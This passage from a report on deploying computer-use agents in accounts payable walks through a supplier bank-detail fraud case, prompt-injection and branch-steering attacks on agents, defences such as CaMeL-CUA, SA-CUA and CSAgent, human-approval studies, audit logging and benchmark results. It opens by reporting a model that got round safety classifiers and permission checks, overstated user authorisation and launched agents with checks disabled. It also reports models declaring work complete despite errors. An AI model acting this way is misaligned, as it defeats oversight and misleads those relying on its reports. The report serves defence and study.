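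Newer models can also bypass limits. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. In a payment process, an exaggerated claim of authorisation would be especially harmful if another model or a busy clerk relied on it.

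### Planning before the model sees untrusted content

Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested try to recognise an attack or to make the agent more cautious. Another approach arranges the software so that planted instructions cannot reach the model that decides what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, do this with two models. In the supplier case, their system, known as CaMeL-CUA, would work roughly as follows:

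1. A planning model receives clerk A's instruction but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise, such as a login window or an error message.
2. A second model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions, such as where the "Save" button is or whether a warning is showing.
3. The program uses each answer to choose between branches that the planning model has already written.

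A sentence in the PDF about two affiliated companies would reach only the second model, which cannot add steps to the program. But the planning model has to include steps for many possible situations in advance. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

The system retained up to 57 percent of the unprotected agent's performance on 109 desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system solved 28.4 percent of the tasks. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for payments, because a company can't make five attempts at paying an invoice and keep the best.

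Foerster and colleagues also describe a remaining weakness they call branch steering. An attacker who cannot add a step may still deceive the second model about what is on the screen, so that the program takes a harmful branch it already contains. For example, a planner may include a branch for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice can trigger it. Their branch-steering attacks got past the extra checks they had added. Choudhary and colleagues found a related weakness in how the system locates buttons. The plan was to upvote a particular post, but in four of five runs planted content made the system click the downvote button on another post.

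Their own system, Secure-CUA, plans one action at a time, so it can adapt to what has happened so far. It masks the untrusted parts of the screen before the planning model sees it. The planning model then writes a short program for the next action. Let T be the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part. The program has the form

action = f(T, g(U)),

where g specifies what to take from the untrusted part and f specifies how to use it. The system fixes both before anything reads U. For the supplier's PDF, g would return the account number v, and f would be "type v into the account field of supplier 1047". The PDF can change v but not the record, the field or the kind of action. The model that locates the field also sees only the masked screen, so planted content can't redirect the click.

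Secure-CUA loses far less performance than CaMeL-CUA. On 400 web tasks, with three recent models and five runs per task, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55 percent of the time, compared with 55.12 percent for the unprotected agent and 13.17 percent for CaMeL-CUA. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tasks without attacks and argue that the system's design makes it secure. They assume that the masks cover everything an attacker can write, and in the tests people wrote the masking rules by hand. A company would need such rules for its accounting application, mail program and PDF viewer.

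### When the false value looks right

Secure-CUA could meet its security definition and still send 48,000 euros to a fraudster, because the definition allows the PDF to supply the value v, and the fraudster's account number is a valid value.

Seip and colleagues address this problem in SA-CUA. Like Secure-CUA, it hides untrusted regions from the planning model, but it masks the entire screen first and then uncovers only the regions its rules classify as trusted. When the planning model needs a value from a hidden region, a second model reads it, and the value stays hidden from the planning model until the system endorses it. For this check, a component that has not seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be. Ordinary software then tests whether the two match, so text in the value can't persuade the system to endorse it.

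They compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent. The table gives the results in percent with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planning model.

| | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, 65 tasks: attack succeeded | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tasks: user's task completed | 98.5 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| Substituted values, 78 tasks: attack succeeded | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tasks: user's task completed | 60.3 | 29.5 | 69.2 |
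| 36 desktop tasks without attacks: completed | 58.3 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| 99 web tasks without attacks: completed | 91.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 |

SA-CUA stopped every attack and completed more of the tasks that had substituted values than the unprotected agent did. In the last two rows, which had no attack, it completed far fewer tasks. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on information that it has no trusted way to check. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, or 4.2 times as many when the provider reuses repeated text. It does not protect confidentiality, so the agent could still disclose supplier data to the wrong person.

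The supplier's new account number is this kind of information. The file contains only the old number, so nothing inside the company can confirm the new one. The trusted source has to be the supplier, reached by phone. Following the same principle, clerk B should ask the supplier's bookkeeper to read out the new number, and should type it in before looking at the one in the PDF. Software can then compare the two. If clerk B reads the PDF's number aloud and asks whether it is right, a distracted bookkeeper may just say yes.

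### Policies that depend on context

Isolating the planning model does little against overreach. Choudhary and colleagues treat the agent's models as trusted, and a planning model can write an unauthorised step, such as creating a duplicate supplier record, into its own program. With CaMeL-CUA, someone could at least read the whole program before it runs. A more general safeguard is to check the action itself, whatever led the model to choose it.

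*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that performs this check in the operating system. While building an application, developers write rules stating which user requests and circumstances permit each sensitive function. They can use a language model to help write them. When the agent is about to click, CSAgent identifies the button under the cursor, looks up the function behind it and checks the rule. A rule for the accounting application might allow "create supplier" only if the user has asked for a new supplier, which would block the duplicate record.

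On a benchmark of Android applications, CSAgent let through 1.21 percent of forbidden actions. Gong, Li and colleagues simulated these actions by pairing user requests with actions that didn't match them, so the figure measures how complete the rules were, not how often a live model would attempt a forbidden action. After one round of corrections to the rules, CSAgent blocked all of them. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call tools by name, it reduced the success rate of attacks using planted instructions from 47.18 to 1.97 percent. Averaged over three benchmarks, it lowered task completion by 9.33 percent and increased running time by 6.83 percent. These effects are modest compared with those of SA-CUA, although the tests and models differ.

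Connecting buttons to functions required the applications' source code, which a company seldom has for an old accounting package. The company would need the vendor's help or have to write rules for the most dangerous buttons itself. The rule for "save bank details" would also have to check the account number, because a rule that checks only that clerk A requested a change for supplier 1047 would let the fraudster's number through. If the number must match the one clerk B took down by phone, the save fails whether the model misread the letter, relied on a forged one or made the number up.

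## What do a human confirmation and an activity log prove?

A click on "Approve" proves that someone using clerk B's login answered a prompt, but not that the clerk phoned the supplier or that the prompt described what the model then did.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent on programming tasks, distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as running a test, and effective oversight is finding the error and dealing with it. Clerk B could feel certain about a request without phoning anyone, or phone the supplier and still overlook a wrong digit. The company has evidence of more than a click only if it records what she did and what she found.

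### Who decides whether to ask?

The same "Do you want to continue?" dialog can come from the model, the harness or the workflow engine.

If the model determines when a reviewer gets a question, no situation is guaranteed to trigger one. Microsoft's computer-use tool has a human supervision feature that works this way. The agent can pause and send a reviewer a question, for instance when a required value is missing, and the reviewer also gets a notice when the model detects possibly malicious instructions. Microsoft explains in its FAQ that probabilistic model behaviour triggers the questions, so they may not appear when a person would want a pause. It advises against relying on them as a fail-safe and says they don't guarantee enforcement of a company's own rules. The instruction "always ask before changing a bank account" therefore isn't a control, because it only makes a question more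 likely.

According to the setup guide that Microsoft published during the preview, a reviewer who didn't start the run probably cannot see its activity, and so cannot properly verify the request. Separation of duties suggests that if clerk A starts the run, clerk B should review it, but clerk B may then have to answer a question about a screen she can't see. An unanswered request fails safely, because it expires and the run stops.

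The April 2026 version of the same guide includes a sample instruction for copying an invoice from a PDF into a form. The instruction ends with "Submit the invoice form, no confirmation needed." The FAQ still restricted financial transactions in June 2026, but that restriction may not apply here, since submitting a form moves no money. If a company's system pays submitted invoices automatically, however, the invoice would go from PDF to payment without anyone confirming it.

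A harness carries out the model's actions, so it can hold those on a set list until a person responds. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to financial transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The hold works only if the harness recognises the action and nobody has switched the hold off. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, members can by default choose a mode that approves actions automatically, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode was active during the run.

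A harness also shows its confirmation prompt to whoever is using the session, who may be clerk A. The workflow engine requires a named approver, and the case doesn't advance until clerk B approves it. Both rules are enforced, but only the engine's rule enforces separation of duties.

### How often people approve the wrong action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

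Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both together would still have let 110 through.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The check looks for destructive or irreversible commands, and a change to a supplier's bank account is neither if the request is genuine, so the check would not replace clerk B's phone call.

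In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people seem to think harder about a plan. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with 48 participants, found that strategies based on reviewing a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but didn't help people nearly as much to correct such an action once it was visible. Clerk A could usefully confirm the plan before a run, but someone would still have to check the change itself.

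People also rarely notice when an attacker has manipulated the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic office and technical tasks to do with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Across nine scenarios, 8.6 percent of participants perceived an attack and 2.7 percent identified it correctly, although 75.3 percent felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

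People also approve overreaching actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time accepted 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 percent. Participants who had first written their own permission rules accepted 133 of 199, or 66.8 percent. Those rules determined which actions the second group saw, so the difference doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

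Players of a browser game had a better detection rate. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 of their decisions to approve or deny commands under time pressure. They knew threats were coming, and about a third of the commands were threats. In an accounts department, nearly all requests are genuine, so clerk B gets very little practice at spotting a forged one.

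*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human oversight of screen-based agents helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested six screen-based agents and 39 people on 234 adversarial web pages, and many of the attacks that misled agents also worked on people.

Too many prompts lead users to stop reading them or to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation that reducing the number of prompts helps only if those that remain are the ones that matter. For the accounts department, this favours asking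 clerk B to confirm bank-detail changes and large payments rather than every click.

### What the approver needs to see

Products differ widely in what their confirmation prompts show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that show only "Allow this action?", others that show the raw command, and others that also explain the risk.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such differences matter. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, and the request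 doesn't show what the file contains.

The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
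| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The interface in the last row shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact action and a one-sentence description of its combined effect. In the auditor example, the description is that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows. Each claim links to the events behind it, which come from a trusted recorder and not from the agent's own account.

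Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95 percent interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface.

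The recorder's software can also miss a consequence. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violating checkpoints. When it lacks evidence, it reports "unknown", and in the tested setup it then blocked the action. Used to block actions in this way, it reduced the unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

For the supplier's request, clerk B would need roughly the following.

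| What clerk B sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The current account number and the date of its last change | Supplier database |
| The proposed account number and any other field that would change | The change that the engine is holding |
| The original request, with the sender's full address and the time of arrival | Mail server |
| The callback: the number dialled, the person reached and the account number read out | The phone number on file before the request arrived, and clerk B's own entries |
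| The unpaid invoices that would go to the new account, here 48,000 euros | Ledger |

The screen should hide the proposed account number until clerk B has typed in the one she heard on the phone. It should list every field that would change, because *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that an approval protects only the effects named in the request. Her approval should also name the current version of the supplier's record, so that any later edit to the record invalidates the approval.

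The model's summary is best left off this screen because it is easier to read than the mail and the callback entry, and clerk B may read only the summary.

A company can measure how effective its oversight is by occasionally sending its approvers forged requests, with payment blocked. This may also make approvers more careful. In a study by Li and colleagues, over 90 percent of the participants who perceived the risks said they became more cautious after experiencing the attacks.

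### Joining the application's log to the harness's log

In the earlier example, a supplier complains in March about its missing payment. The accounting application's log shows that account AP-1 changed supplier 1047's bank details at 10:42:07. The harness's log contains a screenshot of the supplier form, a left click at certain coordinates, and reasoning text stating that the model is saving the new number.

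Neither log is sufficient. The application's log proves that the record changed, but "AP-1" doesn't identify the request, the run or the person who started it. The harness's log shows what the model saw and asked for, but a click on "Save" doesn't prove that the database accepted anything. To connect them, the systems need shared identifiers:

1. The workflow engine assigns the case number 2291 and passes it to the harness, which attaches it to every event along with a run number and a step number.
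2. When the application saves the change, it returns a transaction number, and the harness stores this with the step that caused it.
3. An investigator can then go from the changed record to the transaction number, from there to the model's step, and from the case number to clerk B's approval.

If an old application doesn't return a transaction number, the investigator has to match log entries by account, supplier and time. This is reliable only if the clocks agree and only one run uses the account at a time. If two agents share AP-1 and both edit supplier 1047 within a few seconds, the logs may not show which one entered the false number.

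Anthropic provides identifiers of this kind for Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork can send a company a stream of events in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring data. All events from one user prompt carry the same prompt number. The stream also records whether a user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether existing permissions let it run automatically. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* adds that a shared user identifier connects these events to the company's other Claude records. These identifiers connect Anthropic's records only with each other, so the company still has to link those records to its accounting system.

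For a process like the supplier change, the joined record should answer at least these questions.

| Question | Minimum fields | Kept by |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent identity, application account, person who started or scheduled the run | Identity system and harness |
| For which case? | Case, run and step numbers | Engine and harness |
| With what setup? | Model version, version of the instructions, approval mode | Harness |
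| What did the model see? | The screenshot before the action | Harness |
| What did it do? | The requested action, and whether the harness ran or blocked it | Harness |
| What changed? | Record, old and new values, transaction number or error | Application |
| Who approved it? | Approver's login, what the screen displayed, result of the callback | Engine |
| When? | A time for each event, from synchronised clocks | All of them |

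With these fields, a company can trace the change to an account, a run and an accountable person. The screenshots may also show why the change happened, for example if a planted sentence is visible in the supplier's PDF.

### What stated reasoning cannot prove

The model generates its reasoning text, just as it generates the clicks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) cites several works showing that generated explanations may not match the process that produced the result. Investigators may be tempted to treat reasoning text as testimony because it looks like a clerk's explanation of a decision.

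In a study with 12 people, one activity log was wrong. A computer-use agent had to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, and one participant ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order as well. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

In the supplier case, the sentence "The supplier confirmed the change by phone" proves only that the model wrote it. The phone system's record would show that a call took place, and clerk B's entry would show what she heard. Harmless reasoning in the model's text doesn't rule out an attack, because a model that takes a forged letter as genuine will describe the change as routine. The text is more useful as a lead, since it may direct an investigator to the screenshot where the mistake began.

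Presenting an agent's work more clearly only partly helps people check it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

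### Detecting altered and missing records

A log is weak evidence if the people or software under investigation can rewrite it. One protection is to link the records with a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. For record rᵢ, the system calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

so that each fingerprint also depends on all the earlier ones. If someone changes the account number in record 40, the fingerprint of record 40 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone that administrator doesn't control, such as its external auditor.

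A fingerprint reveals alterations to a log, but it doesn't show that the log was complete to begin with. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from a provider of verification infrastructure that had observed 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been partial. For 74, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a reading is valid, but it covers only the beginning of the file.

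Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. Records can also disappear before anyone seals them. In Jing's four-role experiment, several processes writing to one log at the same time lost between 9.66 and 31.32 percent of the records. If the harness numbers each step before writing it to the log, missing records will at least leave visible gaps in the numbering.

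### What Anthropic's records of Cowork include

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, through which companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

Anthropic has since closed part of this gap by adding transcripts of Cowork sessions to its Compliance API. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced them as a beta for Enterprise customers, and *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* now lists them without the beta label. The separate audit log seems to have changed less, since Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations, but no Cowork events. The announcement covers only the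 Compliance API, so a company that relies on data exports should test whether those exports now include Cowork.

The transcripts also leave out much of what an investigator would want from a computer-use run, such as the screen Claude was looking at when it asked for a click. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, they contain prompts, responses, and tool calls with the text of their results, but no images or model thinking. For sessions on a user's own machine, they show what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device".

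Computer use also requires a different set of records. On Team and Enterprise plans, it works only in Anthropic's newer combination of chat and Cowork, once an owner has turned it on, and not in tasks that a user starts with the Cowork option. The company has to retrieve those conversations through the Compliance API's chat functions instead of its session functions. If the company builds its own harness on Anthropic's developer platform, the harness has to keep the log because the Compliance API returns no prompts or responses.

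### Retention and personal data in screenshots

The harness's log should be kept at least as long as the audit trail it helps to explain, and the law may set that period. Default retention periods vary widely. Anthropic keeps transcripts of Cowork sessions on users' machines for six years, but for only 30 days if the organisation has turned on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default retention period, and those that Claude starts from a chat are deleted with the chat. Audit log exports go back 180 days.

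Expiry can also distort a record. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic applies the retention period separately to each model call, and the session's listed start time becomes later as its oldest calls expire. A session that began before clerk B's approval could later appear to have begun after it. The transcript marks the missing part, but the list of sessions doesn't, so a company should export important sessions before they start to expire.

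Screenshots are the hardest records to keep, because they capture everything on the screen. An image of the supplier form might include the bookkeeper's name and phone number, a preview of an unrelated email, or the private account of a supplier who works alone. Copies can also end up in unexpected places. Microsoft says its tool posts screenshots of the machine in the chat when someone uses it in a conversation. The safety checks on Cowork's browser tools can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy. Text transcripts need care too, because Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in the ones it returns.

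Cropping each image to the relevant form would protect other people's data, but it could remove the planted sentence that explains the model's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full images, let only a few investigators open them, and delete them sooner than the text fields unless someone disputes the payment. If the company keeps each image's fingerprint after deleting the image, it can check whether a copy that turns up later in a dispute has been altered.

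## What must be reviewed as a change when the work depends on a model?

A company has to review anything that can alter what the model enters, approves or sends, even if nobody has edited the workflow. Reviewing changes to a workflow engine or an RPA script is simpler because the behaviour follows from text that people can read.

For example, when an administrator raises the payment limit from 10,000 to 12,000 euros, the edit creates version 15 of the rules, which differs from version 14 by one line. A colleague tests version 15 with payments of 11,000 and 13,000 euros, and a manager approves the release. If something goes wrong, the administrator restores version 14, and the workflow engine behaves as it did before.

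This review needs a version number, a readable list of what changed, a test, an approval and a way to restore the previous version. With a model, the list of changes is the hardest to replace. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a reviewer who compared them across two versions still couldn't tell which version would misread a supplier's letter. Restoring the previous version is also less certain, because it usually runs on the provider's computers.

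### Eight changes that leave the workflow untouched

| What changes | Who can see it? | Who can hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider, and the company if it logs the version | The company, while the provider still offers the old version |
| Provider's safeguards | The provider; the company may notice only refusals or odd results | Usually only the provider |
| Instructions | Whoever edits them | The company, if it keeps them under version control |
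| Harness | Its developer | The company if it runs its own, otherwise the vendor |
| Screen resolution | The IT department | The company |
| Application layout | The application's vendor, and the company if it has a test copy | The company for installed software, usually the vendor for a web application |
| Permissions | The administrators of the identity system | The company |
| Stored memory | Often nobody, unless the harness records it | The company, by freezing or clearing it |

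A provider's safeguards can change which model does the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, and that Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to R&D World (2026), Fable 5 falls back to the older Opus 4.8 mid-task when a safety classifier fires. At a drug manufacturer, an ordinary invoice for biological reagents could conceivably trigger this, and a model that the company never tested would then finish the case. The harness should therefore log the model version at every step and return the case to clerk A if the version changes partway through.

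The harness can affect results even when the model stays the same. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), an XLANG Lab benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 percent of the tasks with one action per step and 18.2 percent with several. The difference is about five tasks, and some of it may be chance. Vendors also update the harness and model together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a faster harness for Codex, the company's coding agent, alongside the new model, so a customer who adopted both would need further tests to tell which one caused a new error.

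Screen resolution matters because the model returns pixel coordinates. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, which improves click accuracy, and reminds developers who shrink them to convert the coordinates back. Suppose a harness shrinks a screen of 2,880 × 1,800 pixels to half its width and height, then doubles the coordinates the model returns. If the IT department changes the screen to 1,920 × 1,200 and the model still receives images of 1,440 × 900, the correct factor becomes 1.33. A "Save" button at (600, 300) in the model's image is at (800, 400) on the screen, but a harness that still doubles the coordinates will click at (1200, 600).

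Changes to permissions or memory can change the model's route. If an administrator adds the bulk-import screen to clerk A's role for an unrelated project, the model gains access to that screen too. Some harnesses also let a model keep notes between runs. After a few easy cases, it might write that supplier 1047's requests are always genuine, then read that note before the next case. The note would work like an instruction, although nobody had approved it as one. The simplest remedy is to start every run with the same approved notes, or with none.

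### A new field on the supplier form

Suppose an update to the accounting application adds a required field to the supplier form, a drop-down list called "Verified by" with the options "Phone", "Email" and "Not yet verified".

An RPA script fills in the fields it was written to fill and clicks "Save". The form rejects the entry because the new field is empty, and the script stops. The process owner decides that the script must always select "Not yet verified" in clerk A's step, since clerk B phones the supplier later. A developer adds a line to the script, a colleague tests it, and a manager approves the new version. The department has lost perhaps a day, but a person has decided what the field means before the script fills it in.

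A computer-use model gets the same rejection, reads the three options and chooses "Email" because the request came by email. It saves, and the case moves on to clerk B without an error message. Three weeks later, every changed supplier record shows the account as verified by email, although nobody verified it that way. If another team then sets the engine to skip the phone call for verified accounts, the model's guess will have removed clerk B's check.

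The model might have chosen "Not yet verified", and the records would then be correct. But the process would still depend on a choice nobody had reviewed, and the next model version might choose differently. If the new field were optional, a script that finds fields by name wouldn't stop either. It would leave the field empty in every case, whereas the model might fill it in for some suppliers and not for others, which is harder to notice.

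Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, measured how agents react to altered screens. They ran 207 web and phone tasks on clean screens and again with everyday disturbances such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. A task counted as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. All seven agents completed fewer tasks on the disturbed screens, with relative drops of 13.8 to 42.9 percent for the five web agents. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, avoided unsafe actions in 98.6 percent of clean runs but 78.6 percent of disturbed ones.

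They also compared the routes. Their measure is roughly

ADR = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of steps one would have to substitute, delete and insert to turn one route into the other, and N is the number of steps in the clean run. When both runs succeeded, the average was still 0.81, or about eight edits for a ten-step run. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, since two runs on an unchanged page can differ as well. Visual disturbances reduced success the least, by 16.0 percent, but changed the routes the most, with an average ADR of 1.15.

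The company can make the process stop when the supplier's form changes. Before each run, ordinary software can compare the form's field names, options and required-field marks with an approved list. If anything differs, the harness doesn't start the model, and the case goes to clerk A. The strict selectors that make RPA scripts fragile work quite well for this check. If an old application exposes only pixels, the software can compare a picture of the empty form with an approved one, though this will raise more false alarms.

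### What current models can do, and how they fail

The best models now make few mistakes on short office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026) reports scores of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models edited Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in a browser, seeing only screenshots, and software with fixed rules then checked the saved files. The score gives partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks completed without error. Two of the 52 tasks, which involve following a drawn line, account for most of the lost points, and Opus 5.5 scored 100 percent on the other 50.

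Artificial Analysis examined seven models closely and found that misreading the screen caused 48 to 100 percent of the points each one lost. Five of the seven lost no points to faulty clicking, typing or saving. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. In the supplier case, the typical remaining error would be a wrong account number in the right field, followed by a message that the change is complete.

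Longer tasks are much harder. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and often cross several applications. In one, the agent fills in an expense claim from receipts and bank records, and a new email may arrive partway through that changes what it should claim. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The table combines results from the benchmark's own paper, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and Steel.dev's leaderboard.

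| Model | Completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June 2026 tasks, run by the benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Best entry on the Snorkel AI leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic on the August tasks, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI on a subset of the August tasks |
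| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Run by Google on the same subset, best of three runs |

Completion has roughly doubled since June, although the tasks and grading have also changed. Neither leaderboard for this benchmark lists the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5 percent and Fable 5.2 at 46.9 percent, but graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of that test's public tasks.

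A model's scores also vary with the test. The Snorkel AI leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and batched actions, at 44.3 and 31.4 percent. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces a table from Anthropic that puts it at 39.6 percent. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may explain part of the spread. A company should therefore give its own acceptance test a version number, or it won't know whether a better result comes from a better model or an easier test.

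*OSWORLD 2.0* describes failures that are relevant to accounts work. Models in the June runs forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification, though they seldom had trouble with basic clicking. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on noticing and repairing their own errors. Changing one supplier's account number is much shorter than the benchmark's tasks, so the completion rates don't apply to it. But a model given the whole case, from the first email to the payment, would be doing the kind of work the benchmark tests.

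Microsoft publishes much lower figures for its computer-use tool, about 80 percent success on web tasks and 35 percent on desktop applications. It doesn't date the measurements or describe the tasks. On the same page, Microsoft calls the tool an "early-stage capability", so the figures may predate the general release in May 2026. Because they describe one product, they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. A company buying this product for an old desktop application should still ask Microsoft for current figures, especially since Microsoft also lists drop-downs and date pickers as difficult controls.

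A good final result can also hide weak intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on this measure, compared with 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld, which checks only the outcome.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested whether models understand what an action changed on the screen. In one task, models had to put three shuffled screenshots from a recording in the correct order. The best result was 65.1 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. In another, models saw the screen just before and after an action and had to identify the action. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags.

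Recognising that someone clicked is easier than telling whether the click worked. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. A model that has just clicked "Save" on the supplier form may have equally little evidence that the form was saved.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Before a model enters real account numbers, the company should test it on cases whose correct entries it knows. Suppose the model gets a fraction p of cases wrong. The chance that n independent test cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this chance falls to 5 percent:

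(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For a department with 20,000 cases a year, the results are:

| Test cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong cases a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. But a model that is good enough can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent limit that 3,000 cases are meant to establish, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing all 3,000 without an error. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 0.16 percent for 3,000 cases. Correcting the instructions and rerunning the same cases until they all pass fits the instructions to those cases, so the final test needs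 new ones.

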